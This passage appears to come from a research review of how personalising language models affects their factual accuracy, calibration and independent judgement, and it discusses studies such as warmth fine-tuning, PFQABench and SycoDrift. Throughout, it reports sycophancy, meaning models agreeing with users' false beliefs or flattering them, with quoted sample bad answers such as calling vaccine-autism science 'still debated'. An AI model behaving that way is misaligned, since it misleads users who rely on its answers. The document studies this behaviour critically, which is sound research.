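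Training a model on a person's own words seems to teach it their style more readily than facts about them. *InterviewSim* (Li, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) collected interviews with 1,000 public figures, averaging 11.5 hours per person, and tested how closely models could match those people's answers to new interview questions. An open model fine-tuned on the interviews captured the speakers' style, but it contradicted known facts about them more often than models given the interviews in the prompt. These facts concerned the speakers' own lives and opinions, so the result doesn't show that such training damages a model's knowledge of the world.

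### When a style preference disturbs reasoning

*Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (Okite, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models stay factually accurate when the prompt states a preference. Its framework, PERG, takes multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, common misconceptions and common sense, and adds a preference that doesn't change which option is correct, such as one for concise answers or practical examples.

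Their main measure is the breakage rate, the share of questions that a model answers correctly on its own but gets wrong once the preference is there:

$$\text{breakage rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{questions right both with and without the preference}}{\text{questions right without it}}$$

Among fourteen models, GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest rate, about 5%. GPT-4o-mini's was 11.5%, and Mistral-7B's was the highest at 26%. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family. Asking models to reason step by step or criticise their own answers did not reliably help.

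A breakage rate of 26% doesn't mean that accuracy fell by 26%, because the measure leaves out questions that a model gets right only when the preference is added. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right without a preference. With one in the prompt, it gets eight of those wrong but eight others right. Its accuracy is still 80%, yet its breakage rate is 10%. A second measure, performance variation, counts changes in both directions. It is one minus the number of questions right both times divided by the number right at least once, which here is 1 − 72/88, or 18%. Most models in the experiment scored above 25% on this measure, and all scored above 8%. The preferences clearly made answers less stable, but it is harder to say how much they lowered accuracy overall.

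There is only partial evidence that brevity cuts reasoning short. Okite and colleagues found individual cases on MMLU where a preference interrupted the model's chain of reasoning, but no consistent pattern across types of preference. On TruthfulQA, whose short questions about common misconceptions need little reasoning, preferences for clarity and concision turned the fewest correct answers into wrong ones. Requests for context or practical examples did so more often, perhaps because they led the models to overthink. A user who rewards short answers may therefore lose accuracy on problems with several steps but not on simple facts.

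PERG compares Mistral-7B with Janus-7B, a version of it fine-tuned on preference data. Despite this training, Janus failed to follow the stated preference in 16% of the cases that it could otherwise answer, about eight points more than Mistral-7B. When irrelevant preferences were added, such as tastes in travel or shopping, Janus's breakage rate rose by 20%, while the other models' rates stayed about the same. Training a model to follow preferences may make it respond to irrelevant ones too. This is only one pair of models, though, and Janus was trained to follow stated preferences in general, not one person's. Okite and colleagues propose a remedy called Pref-Aligner, which has the model answer before it is given the preference and adjusts the style afterwards.

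Information about the user changes how models reason, even on questions with no correct answer. In *DRIFTLENS*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four models stored facts about a user, such as age, occupation or disability, and asked open-ended questions. They sorted each step of the written reasoning by the value it appealed to, and compared the sequence with the one the model produced without the stored facts. The stored facts changed the reasoning by a medium to large amount, much more than meaningless changes to the prompt did, while the final answers remained fluent and plausible. Some of this change is intended, since good advice depends on a person's age, but someone who reads only the final answer would have trouble noticing it.

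### Answers bent towards the user's history

A past conversation contains more than preferences. It also contains names, dates and opinions, some of them wrong, that can leak into an answer. Sun and colleagues define a personalisation-induced error (they call it a hallucination) as a factual question that a model gets right without the user's information and wrong with it. If $\hat y$ is the model's most probable answer, $x$ the question, $u$ the information about the user and $y^*$ the correct answer, such an error occurs when

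$$\hat y(x) = y^* \quad \text{and} \quad \hat y(x,u) \neq y^*$$

The PFQABench benchmark has 1,000 questions for 500 users with long conversation histories. Half the questions need the history, and half are factual questions whose answers should be the same for everyone. Across three open models and four ways of supplying the history, accuracy on the factual half was between 9% and 40%. FPPS, a remedy proposed with the benchmark, raised this to about 80% in most settings when it cancelled the history's effect inside the network wherever it detected a risk. The models must therefore have been able to answer most of the factual questions.

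Those figures are too extreme to describe everyday use. The benchmark is better read as a stress test, because it matches factual questions with users' past sessions in a way that makes interference especially likely. All three models became less accurate as the prompt contained more of the history, and this finding seems likely to generalise. A memory feature that keeps accumulating material could cause more errors over time unless it selects carefully.

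Studies that don't look for conflicts in this way find smaller effects. *PersonaDual* (2026) reports that descriptions of the user cut accuracy on factual questions by up to 8%. It also reports that a model trained to decide when to use the description gained nearly 3% on average when the description suited the question. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), a user's stated opinion lowered accuracy on difficult philosophy questions by 14 points on average without personalisation and by 15 points with it. On law questions, the drops were 15 and 16 points. Personalisation therefore added only about one point to the loss caused by the stated opinion.

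Sun and colleagues also tested whether people who rely on the model pick up such errors. They used small language models as pupils and larger ones as teachers. For each pupil, they sampled 100 questions it could not already answer. The pupil discussed each question with a teacher until it judged that it had learned the answer, then answered alone. Pupils whose teachers could look up the user's history scored 10.5% lower on average than pupils with ordinary teachers ($p = 0.016$).

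The result suggests that errors can pass from a model to its user, but it is a poor guide to how large the effect would be in people. A small language model has few ways to check what a teacher tells it, while a person may know related facts or look the matter up. The statistical evidence is also weaker than the p-value suggests. Two pupils and four teachers make only eight combinations, which aren't independent tests because they share models and questions.

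Sun and colleagues explain the errors by "entanglement", meaning that the internal signals carrying the user's history overlap with those carrying facts. As evidence, they compared the network's final internal state when it answered with and without the history. The two states differed more when personalisation had produced a wrong answer than when the answer stayed right ($p < 0.001$). Entanglement would produce this difference, but so would any other cause of error, because a wrong answer contains different words from a right one, and different words produce different final states. The success of FPPS is somewhat better evidence, since it shows that the facts could still be recovered. However, the strongest version of FPPS removes the history's contribution altogether, so it doesn't show exactly how the two kinds of signal interact.

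All of this concerns material in the model's context. An adapter has no transcript to copy a wrong date from, but it could have learned the same error in training from many conversations.

### Can training for manner alone harm facts?

Personalisation would be much safer if users could train a model's tone without affecting its accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether this is possible. They had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 responses from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve the meaning and the facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewrites, ranging from Llama-8b to GPT-4o. For the four open models they used LoRA, which is also the technique behind most per-user adapters.

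The original and warm models then gave free-text answers to questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories. GPT-4o marked the answers, and human annotators checked a sample. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. In a web summary with the same title, the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) gives the example of whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warm model called coughing "an interesting response" to a heart attack.

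The gap between warm and original models also depended on what else the user said:

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| An emotion (happiness, sadness or anger) | 8.9 |
| Sadness in particular | 11.9 |
| A statement that the stakes were high or low | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
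| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Any fine-tuning can have side effects, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran four checks. They first looked for general damage. Warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on MMLU and school mathematics problems, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The researchers then adjusted for length, because the warm answers were shorter (734 characters on average, against 877 for the originals). Warmth training still raised the error rate by 7.0 points.

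In the most informative check, the researchers trained three of the larger models on the same conversations, rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). These models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. The researchers also tried asking for warmth in the system prompt without changing the weights. This raised error rates too, but the increases were smaller and less consistent than those from training for warmth.

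The experiment is strong evidence that developers can't assume training a model's tone leaves its accuracy unchanged. It is weaker evidence about the effect of tone alone, because Ibrahim and colleagues counted validating language as part of warmth, and telling someone that their idea makes sense is close to agreeing with it. They also trained on rewritten answers rather than on anyone's ratings. But many people reward a model for making them feel understood, so one person's feedback could easily make a model warmer in the same way.

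### Warmth or forgetting?

The results from the cold models don't rule out damage from the fine-tuning itself, because training on direct, concise answers might improve accuracy on factual tests and hide that damage. A neutral comparison would train on the same conversations without rewriting them.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) ran that comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They built a set of 15,870 ChatGPT conversations and made three versions of it: one with the original answers, one with warm rewrites and one in which the tone varied with the subject. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each version. They also built a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions, and made a warm version of that.

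The table averages their scores on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA, three of the question sources in the original warmth experiment. Each figure is the change in accuracy from the untrained model, in percentage points.

| Model | ChatGPT conversations, original answers | ChatGPT conversations, warm | ChatGPT conversations, tone varied by subject | Test-like questions, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.3 | −6.0 | −3.7 | 0.0 |
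| Qwen3-8B | −5.7 | −6.3 | −5.7 | −1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | −9.0 | −5.3 | −8.0 | −0.7 |

Training on the original answers did about as much harm as training on the warm ones. Warm training did slightly more harm in two models and clearly less in the third. When the training questions resembled the test questions, warm training did almost no harm. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the harm is forgetting caused by distribution shift, meaning that the training examples differ from the test tasks.

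This seriously challenges the warmth result but probably doesn't overturn it. Shi and colleagues used small models and about ten times as many conversations, both of which make forgetting more likely. In the first experiment, only the smallest model showed general damage. Shi and colleagues also asked TruthfulQA and MedQA as multiple-choice questions, which leave little room to soften a correction, whereas the warm models in the first experiment made errors in free text and kept their scores on multiple-choice MMLU. Forgetting alone also can't easily explain why cold training on the same conversations did so little harm to the larger models.

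Shi and colleagues' own results leave open the possibility that training for warmth makes models less accurate or honest. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, warm training on the test-like questions lowered honesty in all three models, from 50% to 27% for Llama. Versions trained to use a tone suited to each subject were more honest than the warm ones, but this may be because their training also included firm answers to users seeking agreement. With the ChatGPT conversations, however, the warm models were more honest than those trained on the original answers. In a single preliminary run of reinforcement learning with a reward for empathy, which is closer to training on approval, a 7-billion-parameter model became more empathetic but less honest and worse at recalling facts.

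Both effects are probably real. Small models trained heavily on unrepresentative chats forget some of what they had learned, and warmth causes further errors when a model has to correct someone in free text. Personalisation training risks both, because one person's conversations are never a representative sample of tasks. Comparing a personalised model with one trained on the same person's prompts but with neutral answers would show which effect is larger.

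No one appears to have repeated the warmth training on the strongest models of late 2026. The nearest evidence comes from prompts, and it suggests that current models can be both kind and firm when instructed to be. *FIGS* (2026) tested a system prompt that called for proportionate warmth and firmness under pressure. The prompt cut GPT-6-Astra's rate of sycophantic answers from 27.4% to 8.2% without making it worse at acknowledging users' feelings, and cut the rate by roughly half or more in three other recent models. The researchers tuned the prompt by hand against their own scoring rules, so other tests might show less improvement.

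Results also depend on the model. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) compared 13 open models playing agreeable and disagreeable characters. Playing agreeable characters made Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B notably more sycophantic, but had much less effect on GPT-OSS 20B and Granite 3.3 2B. Both warmth experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, so their results for that model may overstate the risk for others.

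### How far a trained manner spreads

A user's feedback covers only the subjects they talk about. If someone trains a model to agree with them about their legal disputes, its answers about money or medicine may or may not also change.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured this kind of spread in five open models. They call a consistent pattern of behaviour a persona, and studied two: giving unsafe advice and being sycophantic. They trained the models on answers that showed one persona in a single subject, such as medical or legal advice. They then used another model to judge how often the persona appeared in that subject and in subjects the training didn't cover.

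The two rates followed a simple rule across models and training settings:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

$p_{\text{trained}}$ is how often the persona appears in the subject used for training, and $p_{\text{other}}$ is how often it appears in another subject. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, where 16% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes +1. The slope $\beta$ measures how strongly the behaviour spreads. Suppose training raises the rate in its own subject from 50% to 84%, and the rate in another subject starts at 16%. The second rate then rises to 50% if the slope is 1, but only to about 31% if the slope is 0.5.

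Whatever the rate of sycophancy in the legal or medical answers used for training, the rate in financial, security and sports advice was nearly the same. Unsafe advice usually spread less. When the researchers fitted the relationship between the two rates to four models and used it to predict the fifth, it typically explained 94% of the variation for sycophancy, compared with 67% for unsafe advice.

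Lower-rank adapters and stronger regularisation, two common ways to limit what training changes, did little to contain the spread. They reduced it mainly by making the model learn less. Changing only the last few layers of the network did contain the spread of unsafe advice, but made almost no difference to sycophancy. A habit may therefore spread beyond the subject where the user taught it, even if the per-user adapter is small.

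In these experiments, however, every training answer displayed the persona, while a real user would sometimes reward agreement and sometimes correction. The rule describes how far a habit spreads once a model has it, not how readily one person's mixed feedback would create it.

A model may pick up a habit that its training data doesn't openly show. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes models that became more inclined to agree with users after DPO on apparently neutral data, because they learned the tendency from the models that had written the answers. The data came from a real training pipeline and may still have contained some traces of the behaviour. In personalisation training, users also usually choose between answers written by another model, so a personal model could acquire that model's habits along with its user's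 tastes.

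## Calibration: whether confidence still matches accuracy

A wrong answer does less harm when the model expresses doubt, because the user then has a reason to check. So if personalisation training makes a model less accurate, it matters whether the model also becomes less confident.

A model is calibrated if its answers are right as often as its confidence implies, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Calibration is different from accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time and 60% confident in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to trust.

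*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes three forms of confidence in a language model: the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, the confidence it states in words ("I am 80% sure"), and behaviour such as hedging or declining to answer. A model can have well-calibrated probabilities and still word its answers too confidently. Users normally see only the words, so their feedback is about those. Someone who finds hedging annoying will tend to pick the answer that hedges less, so personalisation training could easily change how certain a model sounds without changing its internal probabilities much.

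### Measuring calibration error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 80 are right, and 100 answers at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10 in the first bin and zero in the second. Each bin holds half the answers, so the calibration error is 0.05.

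Calibration error depends on how the researcher chooses the bins, and a model can score perfectly even if its confidence is uninformative. The model in the example answers 140 of 200 questions correctly. If it gave 70% confidence every time, its calibration error would fall from 0.05 to zero, but its confidence would no longer distinguish more reliable answers from less reliable ones.

Two other measures detect this. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and the original model scores 0.205, while the model that always gives 70% scores 0.210. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The original model scores 0.62, and the model that always gives 70% scores 0.5, the level of chance.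 AUROC measures only ranking, so a badly overconfident model could still score well.

### Confidence about the world and confidence about the user

A model can also be calibrated about what its user will like. If a reward model predicts a 73% chance that someone will prefer one answer to another, it is calibrated when they do so in 73% of such cases. Personalisation training aims at this kind of calibration, and researchers sometimes use the word this way. For example, *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) describes shifting an AI judge's satisfaction scores so that their average matches the user's past average. This corrects for a user who gives nearly everything five stars, but it does not check whether the answers were true.

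A model can become better calibrated to a user's approval while becoming worse calibrated to the truth. Suppose a user's beliefs are right on 75 of 100 questions, and the user approves of 95% of answers that match those beliefs. If a model always gives the user's own answer with 95% confidence, its confidence exactly matches the approval rate. But only 75% of its answers are correct, so it is overconfident by 20 percentage points, and the user's ratings would never show this. The conflict is much smaller for a user who reliably rewards correct answers, such as a specialist rating answers in their own field.

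### What ordinary preference tuning does

Preference tuning on pooled feedback already tends to make models overconfident. OpenAI reported this for GPT-4 in 2023. Citing that report, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense write that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. They also found no calibration figures in the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. This makes it hard to say how well calibrated a current model is before anyone personalises it.

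Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute poor calibration after preference tuning to "preference collapse", in which the tuned model favours an answer more strongly than people do. This can follow from the formulas for preference tuning. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and 70% of raters prefer the first, which gives a fitted reward gap of about 0.85. If the penalty for drifting from the starting model has a weight of 1, the tuned model gives the first answer 70% of the time, matching the raters. If the weight is 0.1, it gives that answer more than 99.9% of the time. Xiao and colleagues argue that the same thing happens with multiple-choice questions, where the model puts too much probability on one option whether or not it is right.

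One person's feedback could make the collapse worse, because someone with firm tastes might choose the same kind of answer 95% of the time where a crowd splits 70–30. That would raise the reward gap from 0.85 to about 2.9. But most methods use one person's few ratings to adjust only a small part of the system, which could make the collapse milder.

The damage also seems repairable. The preference-tuned models that Xiao and colleagues tested had calibration errors of 0.14 to 0.20, and further fine-tuning cut these to between 0.02 and 0.07. But the repair requires questions with known answers, which a user's ratings don't supply, so a developer would have to add them to the personal data.

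Overconfidence isn't specific to training on approval. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers makes models more overconfident. The models it tested on competition mathematics already had calibration errors above 0.3. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports a related problem with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones. As accuracy rose during training, confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well. A fair test of how one person's feedback affects calibration therefore also needs a comparison model with similar training on neutral or pooled data.

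### Rewarding a model for agreeing with wrong answers

Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested whether training a model to agree with false statements harms its calibration. Sahoo used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an open model, on prompts that contained a planted wrong answer. The model received +1 for agreeing with the wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for confident wording. This scheme resembles feedback from a user who is always wrong and always wants agreement. For comparison, Sahoo fine-tuned another copy on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers.

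All three versions then answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU on school mathematics, biology, physics, world history and moral scenarios. Confidence was the probability the model assigned to its chosen option.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 55.6% | 0.097 | 0.060 |
| Tuned on correct answers | 53.9% | 0.099 | 0.037 |
| Rewarded for agreeing with wrong answers | 54.9% | 0.103 | 0.042 |

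Calibration error rose by 0.006 compared with the untuned model, which is not the collapse the paper's title describes. A difference at least that large would occur about 38% of the time if the training had no effect (*p* = 0.38). The last column shows the errors after Sahoo fitted a correction to each model's probabilities on 200 of the questions and applied it to the other 800. Sahoo notes that the model rewarded for agreement was still slightly worse than the one tuned on correct answers. But the untuned model was worse than both, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that sycophantic training does lasting damage.

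This is some evidence that a short run of such training doesn't severely damage a model's calibration on ordinary questions. It doesn't rule out a modest effect, since the 95% interval for the trained model runs from 0.082 to 0.135, and a real rise of 0.02 could easily have gone undetected. The training may also have been too weak to show an effect. From the start, Qwen3-8B corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model further limited how much it changed.

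The test was also poorly matched to the training. The MMLU questions contained no user's opinion for the model to agree with, even if it had learned to agree with people. And because Sahoo measured probabilities, the test would have missed a change in how confidently the model worded its answers, which the reward explicitly encouraged. A better test would put the user's wrong answer in the prompt and compare the model's stated confidence before and after training.

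### Recognising what a user never said

A personal model's answers should also reflect the limits of its information about its user. If someone asks whether they ever mentioned a peanut allergy, and they never did, the model should answer that they didn't. In *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, Deng (2026) compared per-user adapters on this task with retrieval, a form of context personalisation that looks up relevant passages of the user's history and adds them to the prompt.

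Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote life histories for 50 imaginary users. Deng trained one LoRA adapter per user on top of Qwen3-4B, using that user's history and about 12 question-answer pairs drawn from it. The retrieval system gave the same base model the five most relevant passages and told it to say "no, we have not discussed that" if the passages were irrelevant. Each system answered 12 questions per user, six about facts in the history and six about plausible events that were not in it.

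| System | Right when the fact was present | Right when the fact was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Base model without the history | 3.3% | 9.7% |
| Retrieval, with the instruction | 35.3% | 99.0% |
| Adapter | 56.3% | 8.7% |
| Adapter, with a similar instruction | 42.0% | 53.3% |

The adapters recalled more of the facts that were present, but they almost never indicated when a fact was missing. Instructing them to do so when uncertain helped a lot, though they still scored 45.7 points below retrieval.

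Deng gives two sets of figures for the adapters' recall of present facts. In the main results table, recall is 73.7% without the instruction and 70.7% with it. In the appendix, it is 56.3% and 42.0%, and the introduction also has 56.3% for recall without the instruction. The lower figures are probably right, because the appendix describes its numbers as copied directly from the result files. The adapters beat retrieval on recall in both sets, but the instruction lowered their recall by three points on the higher figures and by about 14 on the lower ones. The larger drop suggests that the adapter improved partly by saying "no" more often in general.

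The same caution applies to the retrieval system's 99% on absent facts, because a system that always replied "we have not discussed that" would score 100% on those and zero on present facts. The retrieval system missed nearly two-thirds of the present facts. It still scores higher when both kinds of question count equally, at 67% against 48% for the adapter with the instruction.

Deng attributes this to the adapter's training answers, which all supplied a fact and so included no example of a missing one. The adapter fitted those answers almost perfectly. Retrieval also gives the model passages to check, and irrelevant passages are a sign that the history doesn't contain the answer. With an adapter, the model has to judge whether its own memory contains the answer.

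An experiment on the adapters' weights suggests that recalling true facts and inventing false ones are closely linked. Deng zeroed each adapter's changes to the attention queries (which help determine what the network looks for in the text) in layers 21 to 35 of 36. The rate at which the model recognised that a fact was absent rose from 40.3% to 73.3%, but its recall of present facts fell from 42.0% to 22.3%. Doing the same to an earlier block of layers changed neither figure by more than three points. This fits the idea that the same weights store true facts and produce false ones, but removing the most important part of any adapter might simply make the model behave less as if it knew the user.

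The adapters did much better than retrieval at style. In a separate test on 50 real writers of online short stories, training an adapter on a writer's work raised the probability of each piece of that writer's unseen text by about 60% on average, compared with about 6% for retrieval.

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adapters again recognised absent facts far less often than retrieval did (3.0% against 96.7%). With the instruction in both prompts, the gap was 79 points, larger than on the other model. The adapters also no longer beat retrieval on style. Deng suspects that Llama's heavier preference tuning is responsible, but the two models also differ in size and original training data.

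Adapters also failed on real product ratings. After training on a handful of each user's past reviews, they predicted the exact star rating 31.5% of the time, whereas always guessing five stars would have been right 59.5% of the time. About a fifth of the answers weren't a bare number from 1 to 5, but format alone doesn't explain the failure, because only 34.2% of the answers containing such a number anywhere were right. Deng also reports that accuracy reached 100% once the model could output only the digits 1 to 5. That is hard to believe, because restricting the output to digits doesn't ensure that the model picks the right one. The score may reflect only whether the format was valid.

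Deng calls the failure on absent facts a calibration problem, but the experiment measured whether a model declined to answer, not how its confidence compared with its accuracy. It also tested facts about the user, so it doesn't show that adapters make a model overconfident about medicine or history. And these adapters did not learn from ratings. Feedback might help with facts about the user, because people know their own lives and would probably reject an invented memory, but they are much less likely to notice an invented fact about the world.

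The problem isn't limited to adapters. In *Omni-Persona* (2026), a benchmark of personalisation across different media, Gemini-3.6-Flash correctly handled 60.1% of the questions that had an answer but only 9.2% of those where the person in question was absent. This suggests that a model with good recall can still fail to notice when the information it needs is missing.

### Unfamiliar requests after personal training

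Prajapati and Pushp (2026), in *Does Personalization Break Trust?*, tested whether a model's confidence distinguishes voice-assistant requests that match a known command from those that match none, an ability related to calibration. They used DistilBERT, a small language model, to sort the requests into commands. They tested it before and after personalising it, which they did by fine-tuning it with LoRA on five examples of each new command, as a household might teach its own shortcuts.

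After learning new commands, the model got worse at recognizing unfamiliar requests on all five public datasets. AUROC fell from 0.964 to 0.886 on a dataset that started with about 150 commands, and from 0.945 to 0.687 on one that started with seven. On the larger dataset, 68% of the unfamiliar requests that the model wrongly accepted were matched to the newly taught commands; an even spread would have put about 3% there. Accuracy on the original commands also fell, by 8 to 31 points depending on the dataset.

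When Prajapati and Pushp replaced the confidence score with a measure of how far a request's representation inside the network lay from those of known commands, the drop in AUROC shrank to between 0.004 and 0.091. The network still held most of the information needed to recognise an unfamiliar request, but the model's confidence no longer reflected it well. A developer could therefore recover much of the lost ability without retraining.

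The classifier is far smaller and simpler than a chat model, and it learned from labelled examples in public data, not from a person's approval. But in both this result and Deng's, training a model on a few personal examples, with none showing when to hold back, made it apply what it had learned too readily.

### Evidence from real people's ratings

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to training on real people's own feedback. They used the ratings in PRISM to tune Llama 3.1 8B twice, once on everyone's pooled choices and once with P-RLHF, which also learns a vector for each user. Two years after giving those ratings, 530 of the participants returned and talked to both tuned models, the untuned model, and a version personalised through its prompt, without knowing which was which.

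The results give limited evidence about how confident the models sounded. An AI judge scored how far each model committed to clear positions instead of hedging, and the two tuned models scored 0.11 points lower than the others on a ten-point scale. Participants did not rate more opinionated answers higher, though they were slightly more likely to rank them first. So training on these people's feedback did not make the models sound bolder. However, the conversations were often about values, controversies and feelings, where hedging may be appropriate, and the comparison groups the personal model with the pooled one.

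No published study appears to have measured calibration before and after tuning a language model on a real person's feedback. Kirk and colleagues studied preferences and conversational behaviour, but not whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy.

Such a study would be fairly easy to run with models like these. Researchers could ask each personal model, the pooled model and the untuned one the same factual questions, with and without the user's actual belief in the prompt. They would record both the probabilities and the stated confidence. Sahoo's wide intervals suggest that 1,000 questions are too few to detect a small change in one user's model, but averaging the changes over several hundred users should reveal it. The study would also show whether the harm falls mainly on users who reward agreement.

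## Independent judgement: when agreeing with the user is a mistake

A model can answer questions accurately and with sensible confidence when it doesn't know what the user believes, but still change its verdict once it finds out. Independent judgement means reaching the same verdict on a claim whoever asks, and changing it because of evidence rather than to win approval. The main threat to it is sycophancy, which is agreeing with or validating users when the model should correct them, qualify their claims or resist.

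The definition needs one refinement, because who is asking can be evidence. A pharmacist's claim about a drug interaction deserves more weight than a guess. Bayes' rule gives the right amount of weight in simple cases. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and a model is 90% confident in A, so the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of A. If a source that is right 95% of the time says B, the odds become 9 to 19, and the model should switch to B with 68% confidence. If the user says B and users making similar claims are right 60% of the time, the odds only fall to 9 to 1.5, and the model should stay 86% confident in A. Repeating B more firmly adds almost no evidence.

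Models aren't given reliability figures in real conversations, and Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, leave open how much weight a model should give to a user's stated confidence or claimed expertise. But they judge a change of answer by the support the model had for it at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be right, so a model that follows good evidence to a wrong answer has not lost its independence.

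A model that contradicts users out of habit is no more independent than one that agrees out of habit, since anyone could reverse its answer by stating the opposite view. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore count strongly challenging a valid claim as an error in its own right.

A model can be kinder to someone and challenge them more in the same answer, so independent judgement doesn't require coldness. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, nine models answered personal advice questions with and without a description of the user. An AI judge found the personalised answer more emotionally validating in 66% of comparisons, but more accepting of the user's framing of the problem in only 27% (50% would mean no difference).

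An independent model can still tailor its advice to what the user values. Someone who wants more time with their children and someone who wants to earn as much as possible should get different advice about the same job offer, but the model's estimate of the working hours should be the same for both.

### Four test cases

Suppose a user who believes that vaccines cause autism asks a model to explain the mechanism. The model should answer that vaccines don't cause autism, whether the user is a worried parent or a doctor, though its explanation can be gentler or more technical. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use this example to show that a model can be sycophantic without explicitly agreeing with the user. Their sample bad answer calls the science "complex and still debated", although the question is settled.

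Another user prefers free verse to rhyme. This is a matter of taste, so a model can write free verse for them without losing its independence. But if the user says their own collection is certain to find a publisher, a model that simply agrees does lose independence, because this is a prediction and may be wrong.

If a tenant and a landlord each ask a model whether their city should cap rents, it can explain which policy better serves what each of them cares about, since people disagree about rent caps partly because they want different things. But it should give both the same estimates of how caps are likely to affect rents and new building, and the same account of how uncertain those estimates are. If the estimates depend on who is asking, the model has adapted its factual claims to the user as well as its advice.

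*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that says Tchaikovsky composed a certain violin concerto, and a user who replies with a reference note naming Max Bruch as the composer. The model should change its answer. If the user had only asked "are you sure?", the model could check its work, but the question alone would be no reason to change the answer.

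### What a matching profile does

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' third study tested whether a description of the user makes models agree when they shouldn't. Their other two studies, on human choices and AI judges, concerned training. The test set, SycoDrift, has 3,298 messages based on detailed profiles of 953 invented people. Claude 4.5 Opus wrote each message in one person's voice, picking a trait that would make disagreement awkward. For example, a message might treat the person's expertise as if it covered a field they know little about. The messages cover facts, morals, the user's beliefs about themselves, their work and the nature of AI.

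Fourteen models answered each message under 13 conditions. With no added context, they agreed inappropriately about 22% of the time on average. The table shows the change from that baseline in some of the other conditions.

| What came before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The user's own profile | +7.0 |
| A stranger's profile | +0.3 |
| A long technical conversation | −1.5 |
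| The user's own past conversations | +1.7 |
| A stranger's past conversations | +2.2 |
| The user's profile, then the technical conversation | +2.4 |
| The user's profile, then their own past conversations | +3.5 |

The matching profile raised the rate in all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. It had a smaller effect on factual claims (5.2 points) than on claims about the nature of AI (11.6).

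The stranger's profile is the most useful control. It is the same kind of text in the same place, so it should also have raised the rate if any personal description made models more agreeable. The 95% interval for its effect runs from −0.1 to +0.8, which is consistent with no effect or a very small one. The technical conversation, about 32,000 tokens of mathematics, science and coding, similarly rules out length alone as the cause, at least at that length.

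The controls don't show why a matching profile matters. Because Claude wrote each message around its author's traits, a matching profile often supports the user's credentials, while a stranger's profile doesn't. The models may have treated the profile as evidence for the claim rather than as a guide to what the user wanted to hear. Either would be a mistake when the credentials are irrelevant, but the two might need different remedies.

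Past conversations must work differently, since a stranger's conversations raised agreement at least as much as the user's own. Models may be continuing in the friendly manner of whatever conversation they have just read, but nobody has tested this.

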